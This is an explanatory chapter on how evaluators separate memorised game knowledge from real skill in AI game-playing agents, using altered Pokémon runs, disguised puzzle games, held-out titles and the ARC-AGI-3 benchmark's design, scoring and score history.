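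In these few cases, the probe did not predict performance in the game. If a model did clearly better on the facts it already knew in a test of hundreds, that would be much better evidence that memory had raised its score. But well-documented facts may also be easier to discover, since players write most about the parts of a game that everyone reaches. To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to change the facts so that what the model remembers is wrong, while keeping the game about as difficult.

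## The same agent on known, altered and little-documented games

When an agent finishes a game that its model knows well, an evaluator can check whether memory helped by giving the agent a second game. This game should be as similar as possible, except that the model's memories are no longer useful, and the evaluator should keep the model, harness and number of turns the same. If the agent does about as well in the second game, memory probably contributed little to the first result. If it does much worse, memory is one explanation, but the second game might also be harder, or the agent might be going to the wrong places because of what the model remembers.

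The second game can be an *altered game*, a known game with changed names, rules or maps. New names are the mildest change. If Viridian City gets a new name, a model can't use that name to recall what it learned about the city, but the city is still north of the first town. A model that identifies the game can still use everything it learned about the original. The rewritten Ace Attorney cases in *lmgame-Bench* were mostly this kind of change.

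Changing a game's rules makes learned tactics unreliable. If water attacks stopped hurting rock creatures, a player who had learned to bring a water creature to the first gym would lose there, but could still find the gym. Changing the map instead makes learned locations unreliable. The player would still know that a shop clerk will hand over a parcel for Professor Oak, but not where the shop is.

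Evaluators can also use a fan-made game built from a commercial one. Such a game usually keeps the controls, menus and battle system but has its own story and places, and few people have written guides to it. A model's knowledge of walkthroughs helps much less here than in the original game with new names, but the fan-made game also differs from the original in many other ways.

### Fable 5 in four Pokémon games

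Qingze Hu, the fan who repeated Anthropic's vision-only FireRed run, made the most detailed comparison for a long game. In the summer of 2026, Hu tested Claude Fable 5 on four Pokémon games, all in Chinese translation, and published logs of the main runs. Hu did not repeat any runs, so chance could explain a good part of any difference between the games.

In FireRed, the agent won its first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, it had delivered Oak's Parcel by turn 278 and beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest by turn 679. It then took another 700 turns to reach the next town, more than a third of the turns before the badge, and spent some of them catching and training creatures. This was the run in which it wrote down "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns early, despite being told not to use its memory.

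Hu used Pokémon Crystal as a control. The agent played for 763 turns, restarting from the beginning several times, and never got across Route 29, the first road. It had the correct goals of reaching Cherrygrove City and running an errand for a character called Mr. Pokémon. It also identified the ledges on the road as one-way and recorded each gap it tried. Hu concludes that the model has memorized FireRed like a script, but Crystal only as a list of goals.

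That explanation is possible, but Hu did not test what Fable 5 knew about either map. Crystal is also a famous game, and Ashok and colleagues found that frontier models could recall the steps for progressing through it almost perfectly. For the explanation to hold, Fable 5 would have to know Crystal's story well but its roads badly. Hu argues that vision can't explain the difference because both games were in Chinese, but Crystal is older and has a smaller, coarser picture, so the agent may have had more trouble seeing the gaps in the ledges.

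The agent did better in Sapphire, which is set in a different region. It won the first badge at about turn 1,110 for $50.23, and by turn 2,000 it had reached the second gym leader. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the agent again predicted the story. At turn 539, before entering a wood, it wrote that it expected a fight with a gang member and a scene with a researcher. It also mistook the game for Ruby throughout and never checked, but this did little harm because the two games share most of their story.

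Hu had changed the harness, so the faster badge isn't evidence about memory. *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes the removal of a checklist of what the model should put in its notes. For Sapphire, Hu also removed the advice to press only a few buttons at a time, and the agent went from 3.3 presses per turn to 4.3.

For a game without guides, Hu chose Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026. The player is a new member of the criminal gang that players fight in the official games. Hu reports in *The Brave Wanderer* that after 2,000 turns the agent had only reached the middle of the first mission.

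| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badges | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hu's estimate of equivalent human play | 2.5–3 hours | – | 40–60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 7 h 11 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written by the model | 513,000 | about 690,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | – | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | – | 34 |
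| Repeated frames | 8% | – | 11% |

The agent covered about a third as much human-equivalent play as in FireRed and reported being blocked 3.4 times as often. It mostly had trouble finding its way. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building it described as resembling a Pokémon Center and walked past. At turn 1,570, a side quest sent it to the Pokémon Center on that island, but it went back to the gang's base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the Pokémon Center was.

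Other abilities held up much better. After losing to another recruit, the agent wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its creatures and won. It updated its notes about as often as in FireRed, and repeated frames rose only slightly, which suggests that it wasn't standing still or walking in circles. It also invented a shorthand for drawing maps in its notes. Hu concludes that the weak point is turning pictures into a map, and that walkthrough knowledge had hidden this weakness in the official games.

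### How much of the gap is memory?

Hu treats the difference between FireRed and Team Rocket as a rough estimate of how much memorised walkthroughs help. The estimate needs several corrections, the first of which concerns the harness. Hu describes the harness as unchanged, but had announced Team Rocket, a fan-made game, as the next experiment after Sapphire, so the run presumably used the later version of the harness. If so, Sapphire is the fairer baseline. The Team Rocket run cost 21% more than the Sapphire run, compared with 54% more than the FireRed run, and the model wrote about a third more text than in Sapphire, compared with 80% more than in FireRed. The gap in progress is wider, however, because the agent got further in Sapphire than in FireRed.

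The maps also differ in difficulty. Hu acknowledges that the gang's warehouse is a much harder maze than the quiet town where FireRed begins, and that this could explain some of the gap. The difference is especially likely to affect the count of "blocked", since a maze has more walls to walk into. That count also comes from the model's own prose, and Hu's harness cannot record actual collisions.

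Hu also estimates that the agent completed about 10% of FireRed's main story and 1% of Team Rocket's. These percentages overstate the difference in progress because Team Rocket, the fan-made game, is two or three times as long.

The new game was partly familiar to the model. Its warehouse comes from a late part of FireRed, and the agent correctly recalled that the original had doors with passwords. If the model could recall all of FireRed's maps in detail, it should have had some advantage there. Either the fans changed the area, or the model recalls the opening of FireRed much better than the end.

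Hu proposed a better experiment that would rearrange the map of the official FireRed. The graphics, controls and rules would stay the same, but the model's memory of the route would be wrong. As of early December 2026, Hu does not appear to have published the result.

Hu also ran FireRed with a different model. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that Kimi K3, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still in Viridian Forest after 1,999 turns. It predicted Oak's Parcel too, but did not know whether Oak's laboratory was to the north or south. Hu takes the comparison as a sign that remembering the map matters a great deal. But Fable 5 may also be better at everything else, and K3's longest detour came from an error in its own notes, which had nothing to do with walkthroughs. While rewriting them, it left out that it had delivered the parcel, and then spent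 about 470 turns trying to deliver it again.

### Telling a model not to remember

A prompt that forbids the agent to use memorized knowledge would be a much easier control to set up than a new game. Hu's instructions to Fable 5 included the sentence "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games". *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an outside account of the software behind Anthropic's stream, quotes the company as describing similar short reminders to Claude not to trust its own knowledge.

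Fable 5 arguably followed Hu's instruction exactly. Hu had told it to trust the screen over anything that contradicted it, and the agent waited for the screen to confirm its prediction about the rival before moving on. But a correct prediction still means the agent doesn't have to look for its next goal.

Hu points out that nobody could follow a stricter version of the rule. A model needs knowledge from training to recognise a dialogue box or a health bar, and no clear line separates knowledge of how games work in general from knowledge of how this one works. K3 tried to comply by writing "I shouldn't over-rely on memory" in its reasoning. In a later run, it labelled some recalled facts with a reminder to trust the screen. The instruction seems to affect how a model treats its memories more than whether it has them.

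An evaluator could measure the effect by running the same game with and without the instruction, which Hu did not do. The instruction could also make contamination harder to detect if it leads the model to leave its memories out of the log.

### Official games against fan-made ones

Ashok and colleagues compared two official Pokémon games with two made by fans, Red with Brown and Crystal with Prism. Before any play, they asked frontier models how to progress through each game. The models gave nearly all the steps for the official games and less than 30% for the fan-made ones. This check makes their comparison stronger than Hu's because it shows that the models knew the official games better.

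One agent, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, then played all four games. Its harness let it build maps and notes as it played, but did not read the game's memory or supply facts about any particular game. On the first frame of Red, the agent aimed to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town, though nothing on the screen suggested this. Within 100 rounds of its loop, it had chosen a creature, beaten its rival, reached the next city and collected the parcel. It then got stuck because it forgot that it already had a creature and kept trying to choose another.

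In Brown, the agent left its house and talked to people in the other houses, but did not leave the starting town in the first 100 steps. It then got stuck in a loop and never reached the first milestone, which is getting a creature in the next town to the south. The pattern was the same in the other pair of games, where the agent soon got a creature in Crystal but never got one in Prism.

Ashok and colleagues attribute the agent's progress in Red to contamination. The goal it set on the first frame supports this explanation, but the first milestone is also harder in Brown, where the player has to find another town. In Red, Oak stops the player at the edge of town and leads the way to the laboratory. A person who knew neither game would probably also take longer in Brown, but the experiment included no human players.

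Fan-made games have other disadvantages as tests. Their makers often expect players to have finished the official games and may make the opening harder or explain less. The games can also become documented over time. Hu's logs and videos of Team Rocket Edition, for example, are now public.

### Renamed rules and disguised games

Researchers can control the changes more tightly in short games. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used 35 games written as lists of logical rules. The models received the complete rules and a series of five moves, and had to work out the exact state of the game afterwards rather than play to win.

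The researchers then replaced the names in the rules. A piece called "rook" might become a numbered placeholder such as "term1", an unrelated word such as "chair", or a random string of letters and digits. The rules still described how the piece moved, but a model could no longer infer this from its name. The table shows how often each model got the whole state right, averaged over the 35 games.

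| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

GPT-OSS lost more than three quarters of its score under every kind of renaming. Świechowski and colleagues describe the loss as mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro's result with random strings but not for GPT-OSS. The loss also grew with task length. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9 points below its original score after one action and 18 points below after ten.

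Some of this loss would occur even without any memory of particular games, because meaningful names make any set of rules easier to follow. A person would also struggle to keep track of dozens of placeholders. The growing gap may not appear in long video games, because an agent there can see the new state on the screen after each turn and doesn't have to calculate it.

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised whole games without changing the choices in them. In one version of tic-tac-toe, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so claiming a number is the same as marking a cell on the board:

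| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Another version adds 5 to each number, so the winning total is 30. A third turns the numbers into jumps across a river 15 units wide. Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, and the researchers counted how many of its moves were optimal.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Numbers 1–9 | Numbers 6–14 | River story |
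|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |

Most scores barely changed, though two models fell by more than 20 points in the river story. The results were even steadier for Nim, a game in which players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last one loses. Rada and Lisý disguised the piles as light bulbs and as characters escaping from danger, and reversed the game so that players added stones. The reversed version caused the largest drops, but even GPT-OSS 120B fell only from 98% to 92%.

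A steady score across disguised versions of a game doesn't prove that a model plays without memory, because the model may recognize the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in at least 83% of its reasoning summaries for every version, so it could have used what it knew about the game. The version that uses the numbers from 1 to 9 is also a well-known puzzle, which may be why several models played it better than ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

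The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are better evidence of reasoning. With the numbers from 6 to 14, only 26% of its summaries named the hidden game, but 99% of its moves were optimal. It may have recognised the game more often than its summaries show, but recall alone is unlikely to explain these results.

The model wrote more when the games were disguised, which the scores don't show. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 3,600 in the river story. In a test with a limit on time or money, the extra tokens could lower the score even if the moves were just as good. Evaluators should therefore compare token use as well as progress in both games.

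### Does the model know the original?

Comparing an original game with an altered one reveals reliance on memory only if the model knows the original. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) found that models don't always know the original, even when it belongs to a public collection. They used nine small arcade games from GVGAI, a long-standing test environment for game-playing programs. They gave a model a short recording of play as a grid of text and asked which game it came from.

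The small model Qwen3-8B was right about 80% of the time when an expert wrote the game descriptions. When it wrote the descriptions itself from only the games' names, its accuracy fell to about 45%. Guessing would give 11%, so the model had some information about the games, either from training or from the names themselves, since a name such as "portals" is a clue. Jiwatode and colleagues conclude that training does not give the models a complete understanding of these games.

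They also asked two models to write a game's rules from a recording. Giving Qwen3-8B the name and a description of the game barely raised the similarity between its rules and the real ones, from 0.67 to 0.69 on a scale where identical rules score 1. A model that had memorised the rules should have gained much more from learning the name.

These models had 8 and 32 billion parameters, and a frontier model may well know the games better. But if an evaluator had changed the rules and found no drop in Qwen3-8B's score, the most likely reason would have been that the model knew little about the original game. An evaluator can rule this out before paying for long runs by testing the model's knowledge of the original game, as Ashok and colleagues did.

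### When memory points the wrong way

Changing a game can make a model's memory of it misleading. If the model remembers a shop to the north and the evaluator has moved it south, the model may walk north first, whereas a newcomer would have had an even chance of starting in the right direction. The agent's score then falls both because memory no longer saves turns and because it wastes some, so the drop overstates how much the original score depended on memory.

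In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with scientific laws instead of game rules. A model is given a few measurements from a simulated experiment and has to find the formula behind them. Each task has an original version that follows a real law and an altered version with, for example, a different exponent. Twenty of the laws are classics, and 24 come from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models were unlikely to know.

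Nine models each received four measurements per task. They recovered the exact formula in 18% to 67% of attempts at the classic laws and in no attempts at the altered versions. For the recent laws, they scored about 13% to 21% on the originals and 6% to 11% on the altered versions.

Models did worse on altered classic laws than on altered recent ones, which suggests that familiarity with the classics led them to wrong answers. If altering a law only removed the help of memory, they should have done about equally well on both. This is not conclusive, because Zhao and colleagues altered the two sets in different ways and the altered classics may be harder. Requiring the exact formula is also a strict test. GPT-6 Astra's predictions for the altered classics still earned 0.44 out of 1, compared with nearly 1 for the originals.

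The renamed rules give a second sign of misdirection. All four models in the study by Świechowski and colleagues did worse when names were replaced with unrelated words than with random strings. The difference was 12 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both replacements remove the helpful names, but a word like "chair" also brings in a wrong meaning.

Models can also assume rules that a game lacks. The description of a trading game called *farmers* left out two rules that common sense would suggest, so players kept goods they would normally lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the gaps when researchers asked it about mistakes in the description, but it predicted the game's next state as though the missing rules were there.

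Asking a model what it knows about a game may not reveal such expectations. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a model that declined to state the rules of Trike, an abstract board game, because it did not reliably know them. When it had to program the game without being given the rules, it confidently produced wrong rules in all five attempts. The model may have been guessing rather than remembering, but an agent playing a game also has to act when it is unsure of the rules.

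A rearranged FireRed would probably test whether the model can disregard remembered details that no longer match the game. Hu instead expects it to make the model rely only on what it sees on the screen. Disregarding outdated details is useful, but it is a different ability from exploring a place the model has no information about.

### Separating memory from difficulty

An evaluator can measure how much harder an altered game is by giving both versions to people who know neither. This makes a two-by-two design of maps and kinds of player. The following invented figures show the average number of actions needed to win the first badge.

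| | Original map | Altered map | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times |
| People new to the game | 800 | 1,200 | 1.5 times |

Human results help separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of the altered map, where the agent needed three times as many actions. People with no memory of either map needed 1.5 times as many actions on the altered one. If it is harder for the agent in the same proportion, difficulty alone would raise the agent's count from 1,000 to 1,500. The remaining doubling, from 1,500 to 3,000, would reflect the change in how much memory helped.

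The evaluator needs a different group of people for each map, because anyone who has played one version has learned something about the other. The calculation also assumes that people and agents find the same things hard. An agent that reads maps badly might take three times as long in a maze that slows people down by half, even if it wasn't relying on memory of the original. The evaluator could test this assumption by running the agent on two new maps, one as hard for people as the original and one as hard for them as the altered version.

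Another version of the game could separate the effect of losing useful memories from the effect of being misled by false ones. It would keep the altered map but also change the names and pictures so that the model no longer recognised the game. Suppose people still needed 1,200 actions and the agent needed 2,000. The loss of useful memories would then account for the agent's rise from 1,500 to 2,000 actions, and false memories would account for the rise from 2,000 to 3,000.

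Hu's estimates of human playing time are a partial substitute for this design. A maze that slows people down also adds to the estimated playing time, so the estimates account for some of the extra difficulty. Even so, the agent needed about 40 turns per minute of human play in Team Rocket, more than three times the roughly 12 it needed in FireRed. But Hu did not time any newcomers, and an error in either estimate would directly change this ratio.

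The full design needs many runs because the final figure combines the uncertainty of four averages. If each average has a standard error of 10%, the combined figure has one of about 20%, which is precise enough to detect a factor of two but not a factor of 1.2. At Hu's price of $65 for a first badge, ten runs on each map would cost $1,300, or more if the altered map took longer. None of the long-game comparisons here included both repeated runs and human newcomers.

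## New games kept out of training data

Changing a famous game can make it harder and can mislead a model that remembers the original. Evaluators can avoid misleading the model this way by using a *held-out game*, one that nobody used to train or tune the agent. Some held-out games are commercial releases that came out after the model's training, and some are new maps from a game that generates its own. Researchers also build games for testing.

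### New releases and new maps

The easiest way to test a model on a game outside its training data is to wait for a new release. A model can't have learned from guides to a game that came out after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of Slay the Spire 2, in which the player climbs a tower and fights with a deck of cards collected on the way. The game came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff, and Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges.

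The sequel keeps the basic structure of the first Slay the Spire, which players have documented for years and which the same model had beaten. A model that has learned good general advice about the first game can use much of it in the second. The win is therefore evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can apply what it knows to new cards and enemies, but little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of game.

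A new release also stays new for only one generation of models, because players soon publish guides and the next model may learn from them. An agent with web access can look up the guides while it plays, even if its model wasn't trained on them.

A game with *procedural generation* doesn't go out of date in this way, because the program builds a new map each time someone plays. NetHack, the standard example, randomly generates a new dungeon for every game, so players can't look up where the stairs are in a walkthrough. It also shuffles the appearance of many items, so a pink potion may heal the player in one game and blind them in the next.

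The rules, monsters and items stay the same, however, and NetHack players have documented them thoroughly for decades. A model that has learned not to eat rotten food has an advantage in every dungeon, if it uses that knowledge. Minecraft also combines fixed rules with newly generated worlds. The Gemini 4 agents could not know in advance where the dragon's stronghold was, but a model can learn how to find it from any guide.

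With generated maps, an evaluator can run an agent many times without repeating a map. Some maps are easier than others, so a fair comparison needs either many maps or the same ones for every agent. But a developer can also use the generator to make millions of practice maps. An agent trained on them will have encountered nearly everything the generator tends to produce, even though it has never seen the test map. A high score then shows that the agent can handle new maps of that game, which is a narrower ability than learning a new game.

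### Games built for the test

Researchers who build their own games can change the rules as well as the maps. OmniGameArena introduces twelve such games, and a model shown screenshots of them could not name any.

Once a collection of new games is public, developers can train later models on it, so it gives the clearest results for models that existed before its release. A collection stays useful for longer if researchers keep most of its games private.

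ARC-AGI-3 is the most prominent benchmark of this kind. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to test general reasoning. The foundation set up a small game studio and launched the benchmark in March 2026 with 135 handmade games in three sets.

The 25 public games show people what the benchmark is like. ARC Prize uses 55 *semi-private* games to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers. It keeps another 55 *fully private* games for an annual competition, where entries run without internet access. The designers made the private games work very differently from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less. They also published far fewer examples than for the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private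 one. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one.

### Playing without instructions

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action, or select a cell by giving its coordinates, though many games allow only some of these actions. The grid doesn't change until the agent acts, so thinking slowly doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

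The agent also receives a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explains how to send an action. The agent is not told the rules, what counts as winning, or how ARC Prize will score it. In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. The player has to discover this by trying the keys and watching what happens.

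The designers tried to remove anything that would let a player rely on outside knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green meaning "go". They use only what the paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. Each game has a four-character code for a name, because a descriptive name could give away the game's goal.

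Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, which later levels combine with others. The games are still short, with a median attempt by a human tester lasting 7.4 minutes, while a Pokémon game takes a person dozens of hours. The benchmark tests how well an agent explores and learns something new, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the agent can keep its notes accurate over several days of play.

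### Checking that the games are new and solvable

Different-looking games can have the same solution, so ARC Prize compares the programs that solve them. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. For two games with 100-line solutions, that would be a single program of 100 lines or fewer.

The test's result depends on the programmers' skill, since one may find a short shared solution that another would miss. The test also compares the games only with each other. ARC Prize relies on its designers to judge how similar the games are to existing video games.

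A second group of checks uses random play. If an agent could win by pressing keys at random, winning wouldn't show that it had understood anything. ARC Prize runs random players for up to a million steps and requires that they beat no level after the first. It also maps the positions a player can reach in a level and estimates how often random play would win, which must be no more than once in 10,000 tries. First levels may be easier. Random play beats the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 tries.

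ARC Prize then tests each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco, who see the game once and get no instructions. It keeps a game only if at least two people finish every level. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is true but doesn't mean that most attempts succeed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The two-person rule can admit hard games. If one person in five can finish a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it.

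### Counting actions against people

ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency as well as progress. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent finishes it in a actions, the level score under the current rules is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Squaring the ratio penalises wasted actions heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning and using tools outside the game don't count as actions.

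To get a score for the whole game, ARC Prize averages the level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, and so on. If the agent finishes k levels out of n, its game score also has a ceiling:

ceiling = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The benchmark score is the plain average over all the games. The following invented example has five levels, and the agent does not finish the last one.

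| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | (h / a)² | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | – | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agent earns 5.84 points out of 15, for a game score of 39%. This is below its ceiling of 10/15, or 67%, so the ceiling doesn't affect the score. The ceiling would lower the score if the agent had easily beaten people on all four levels it finished, because four level scores of 1.15 would otherwise give it 77%. Finishing the last level in 100 actions, twice the baseline, would raise its actual score to 47%.

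The published descriptions of the 1.15 limit differ. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which sets out the current rules, also limits the level score to 1.15, so the paper's formula probably has the exponent in the wrong place. In the example, the paper's formula would raise the game score by only about one point.

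The human baseline has changed too. At launch, it was the second-best human result on each level. ARC Prize found that luck influenced this result too much, because in at least one game an early choice could put the best result out of reach. The baseline is now the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of players is even. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates this change and the new 1.15 limit to 14 April and lists no later change to the scoring. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

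People who get stuck on a level have no effect on its baseline, so the baselines for hard levels come from the more successful players. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Very different agents can also get the same score. An agent scores 30% if it finishes every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline, or if it matches the baseline in 30% of the games and makes no progress in the others. An agent can score 100% without matching human efficiency on every level. In a five-level game, an agent that earned the maximum 1.15 on each of the first four levels could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100%.

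To save money, ARC Prize normally stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that slow would earn at most 4% for the level, which is why *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. But stopping also keeps the agent from reaching later levels, which carry more weight, so an agent that understood a game late but then played it well would lose more than 4%.

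### From under 1% to 100%

The first public test was a preview competition in the summer of 2025, with three public and three hidden games. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won with a score of 12.58%. Its entry was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It explored much more selectively than random play, but it still depended on finding a winning sequence of actions by chance.

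The leading language models did worse when the full benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. These results don't show that Tufa's small network was better at the final benchmark, because the games were different.

The table gives the main scores on the semi-private games since then, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. A dash means the list does not state the harness.

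| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | – |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | – |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | – |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | OpenAI's context features |

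Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. In the spring, ARC Prize rewrote its prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organization did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The games were still hard with the new prompt, and Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%.

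GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.78% was still low, but it was the first leading model to finish an entire game in ARC Prize's own tests, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), finished five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort, so its score might have differed at another setting.

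The comparison becomes harder in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

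*Results* lists the higher figure for GPT-6 and doesn't label the harness for later models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the OpenAI features for its 100%. The step from Astra's 62.7% to Gemini 4 Argon's 97.46% may therefore reflect a change of harness as well as a better model. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the scores have no measured margin of error. The small differences between the three highest scores in the table are very weak evidence of which model is best.

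Some new models have not solved the benchmark. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

With OpenAI's context features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even once they could finish the games. The model wrote notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they affected each other, and which actions to take in what order. One note gave the turn, the character's coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize takes this as a sign that the model was building a working description of each game as it played.

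### Mistaking new games for old ones

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) describes in detail how the two models failed, based on 160 recordings of them playing the public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The models repeatedly mistook the new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that ls20 doesn't have. In ar25, it recognized that one object mirrored another's movement, but it kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Tower of Hanoi instead of using that discovery.

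This is similar to what can happen in an altered game, when a model's memory of the original misleads it. New rules make remembered solutions useless, but the model may still act on a resemblance to something familiar. People probably do this too. The recordings suggest that the models were slow to give up an interpretation after events in the game had contradicted it.

ARC Prize doesn't report how often false recognition was the main cause of failure, but it found that the models more commonly identified what an action did but failed to work out the rule behind it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by the sixth step that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint, yet it never combined these actions into a plan to copy the target pattern.

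Opus also finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The first level could be completed this way, but the second required matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake. Finishing an early level is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the rules.

The analysis has two limitations. AI coding agents made the first pass through the recordings, though people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 also did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it in a separate mode that asked for more explanation. Asking for more explanation may have led the model to name familiar games more often than it otherwise would have.

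### Keeping the games secret

The semi-private games can leak because ARC Prize has to send them to the company whose model it is testing. A company that stored a successful run would have the rules, the maps and a complete list of winning moves. ARC Prize's testing policy requires every company to agree to keep no data from the test. ARC Prize also turns off web search, since a model's search queries could reveal parts of a game to others.

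These agreements depend on trust, because outsiders can't inspect a company's logs. ARC Prize acknowledges that some of the material may leak over time, which is why it calls the set "semi-private". It could also leak from a growing number of places. *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for models from eight companies between July and November 2026. If ARC Prize finds that someone has broken its rules, it can remove their scores and ban them from future tests.

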